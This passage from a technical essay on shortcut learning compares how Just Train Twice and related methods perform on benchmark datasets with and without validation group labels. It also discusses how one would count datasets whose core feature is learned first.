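Qiu and colleagues scored guessed minorities on real data as well as on their Boolean strings. In an appendix, they report that the Jaccard and containment scores were poor on all the real datasets they tested, and they name MultiNLI and CivilComments in their discussion. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is negation words such as "not", which are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the cue is the mention of a demographic group.

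Low scores alone do not show that the core feature is learned first on these datasets. Qiu and colleagues point out that the core feature and the cue are hard to separate in text, since deleting a negation changes what a sentence means. The labels are also ambiguous, even for human annotators. An error set will therefore contain many disputed examples, just as it would contain mislabelled ones on a core-first dataset, so the result for a user of Just Train Twice is much the same.

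In experiments by Kuang and colleagues, Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 76.4 to 73.0 percent, but raised it on CivilComments from 50.9 to 59.5 percent and on CelebA from 45.6 to 73.1 percent. So a poor error set doesn't always ruin the final model, and CivilComments may be another case where repeating errors helps partly by balancing the classes. Qiu and colleagues note that training with balanced classes does about as well on real datasets as more elaborate methods.

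### What validation labels hide

Most published results for these methods come from users who knew which group each validation example belonged to. Pezeshki and colleagues compare results with and without this information, taking the figures for Just Train Twice from earlier papers. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Just Train Twice, validation groups known | Just Train Twice, groups unknown | ERM, groups unknown |
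|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 64.3% | 51.0% | 67.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 58.9% | 63.9% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice loses 17 points on average and ends up below ERM on every dataset except Waterbirds. LfF drops from 68.9 to 56.9 percent. The ERM figures come from Pezeshki and colleagues' own runs, so small differences between the last two columns are not very informative, but the 16-point deficit on CivilComments is large enough to matter.

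The loss does not measure how often the core feature is learned first. On Waterbirds the shortcut is learned first, and the loss there is still 15 points because the user no longer knows when to stop the identification model. But the comparison does explain why core-first failures would rarely be published. A user who can see the groups would go back to something close to ERM and report no improvement, when the same method used without group labels might have made the model much worse.

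Validation labels are also less dependable than the benchmarks suggest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several correction methods, though not Just Train Twice, with little data and very strong correlations. The validation set also contained the correlation, as it would in practice, which left so few minority examples that choosing a model by its validation results became unreliable. With 1,000 validation images, two equal classes and a correlation strength of 95 percent, each minority group has 25 images. If the true accuracy on such a group is 80 percent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is enough to reverse many comparisons between methods.

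Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs no group labels, which is to choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 real datasets and found that this works surprisingly well. It is a cautious rule for core-first data. On MCOLOR and CMNIST, where the two classes are alike, it would pick the colour model, as ordinary validation accuracy does, so it would avoid the damage on MCOLOR but give up the benefit on CMNIST.

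### The missing count

No one seems to have published a count of how many real datasets have a core feature that is learned first. *Change is Hard* comes closest in scale. It sorts datasets by the kind of shift and finds that methods help with only some kinds, but this finding doesn't involve the order of learning. Kuang and colleagues measured correlation, Bell and colleagues measured the benefit of reweighting, and Murali and colleagues measured the order of layers on a handful of datasets.

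How often the core feature is learned first depends partly on what counts as a cue. Every large dataset contains thousands of properties that correlate a little with the label, and networks ignore most of them because they are rare, weakly correlated or hard to detect. Counting all of these as cues would put the core feature first in nearly every case, while counting only the cues that people noticed after a model had failed would put it first in almost none. Neither figure would help someone with a new dataset and no suspected cue, who needs to know how often the first feature a network learns is one its builders want. Measuring that would require a sample of datasets that were not chosen because models had failed on them, with labels for several candidate features in each.

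Anyone counting how often the core feature is learned first would also have to state which network was used. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues found that a network starting from random weights failed to learn the bird features at all, while pretrained networks do learn them. In their joined photographs, pretraining also reduced reliance on the spurious cue at every correlation strength they tried. As more users start from pretrained models, a count based on networks trained from scratch would probably overstate how often the spurious cue is learned first.
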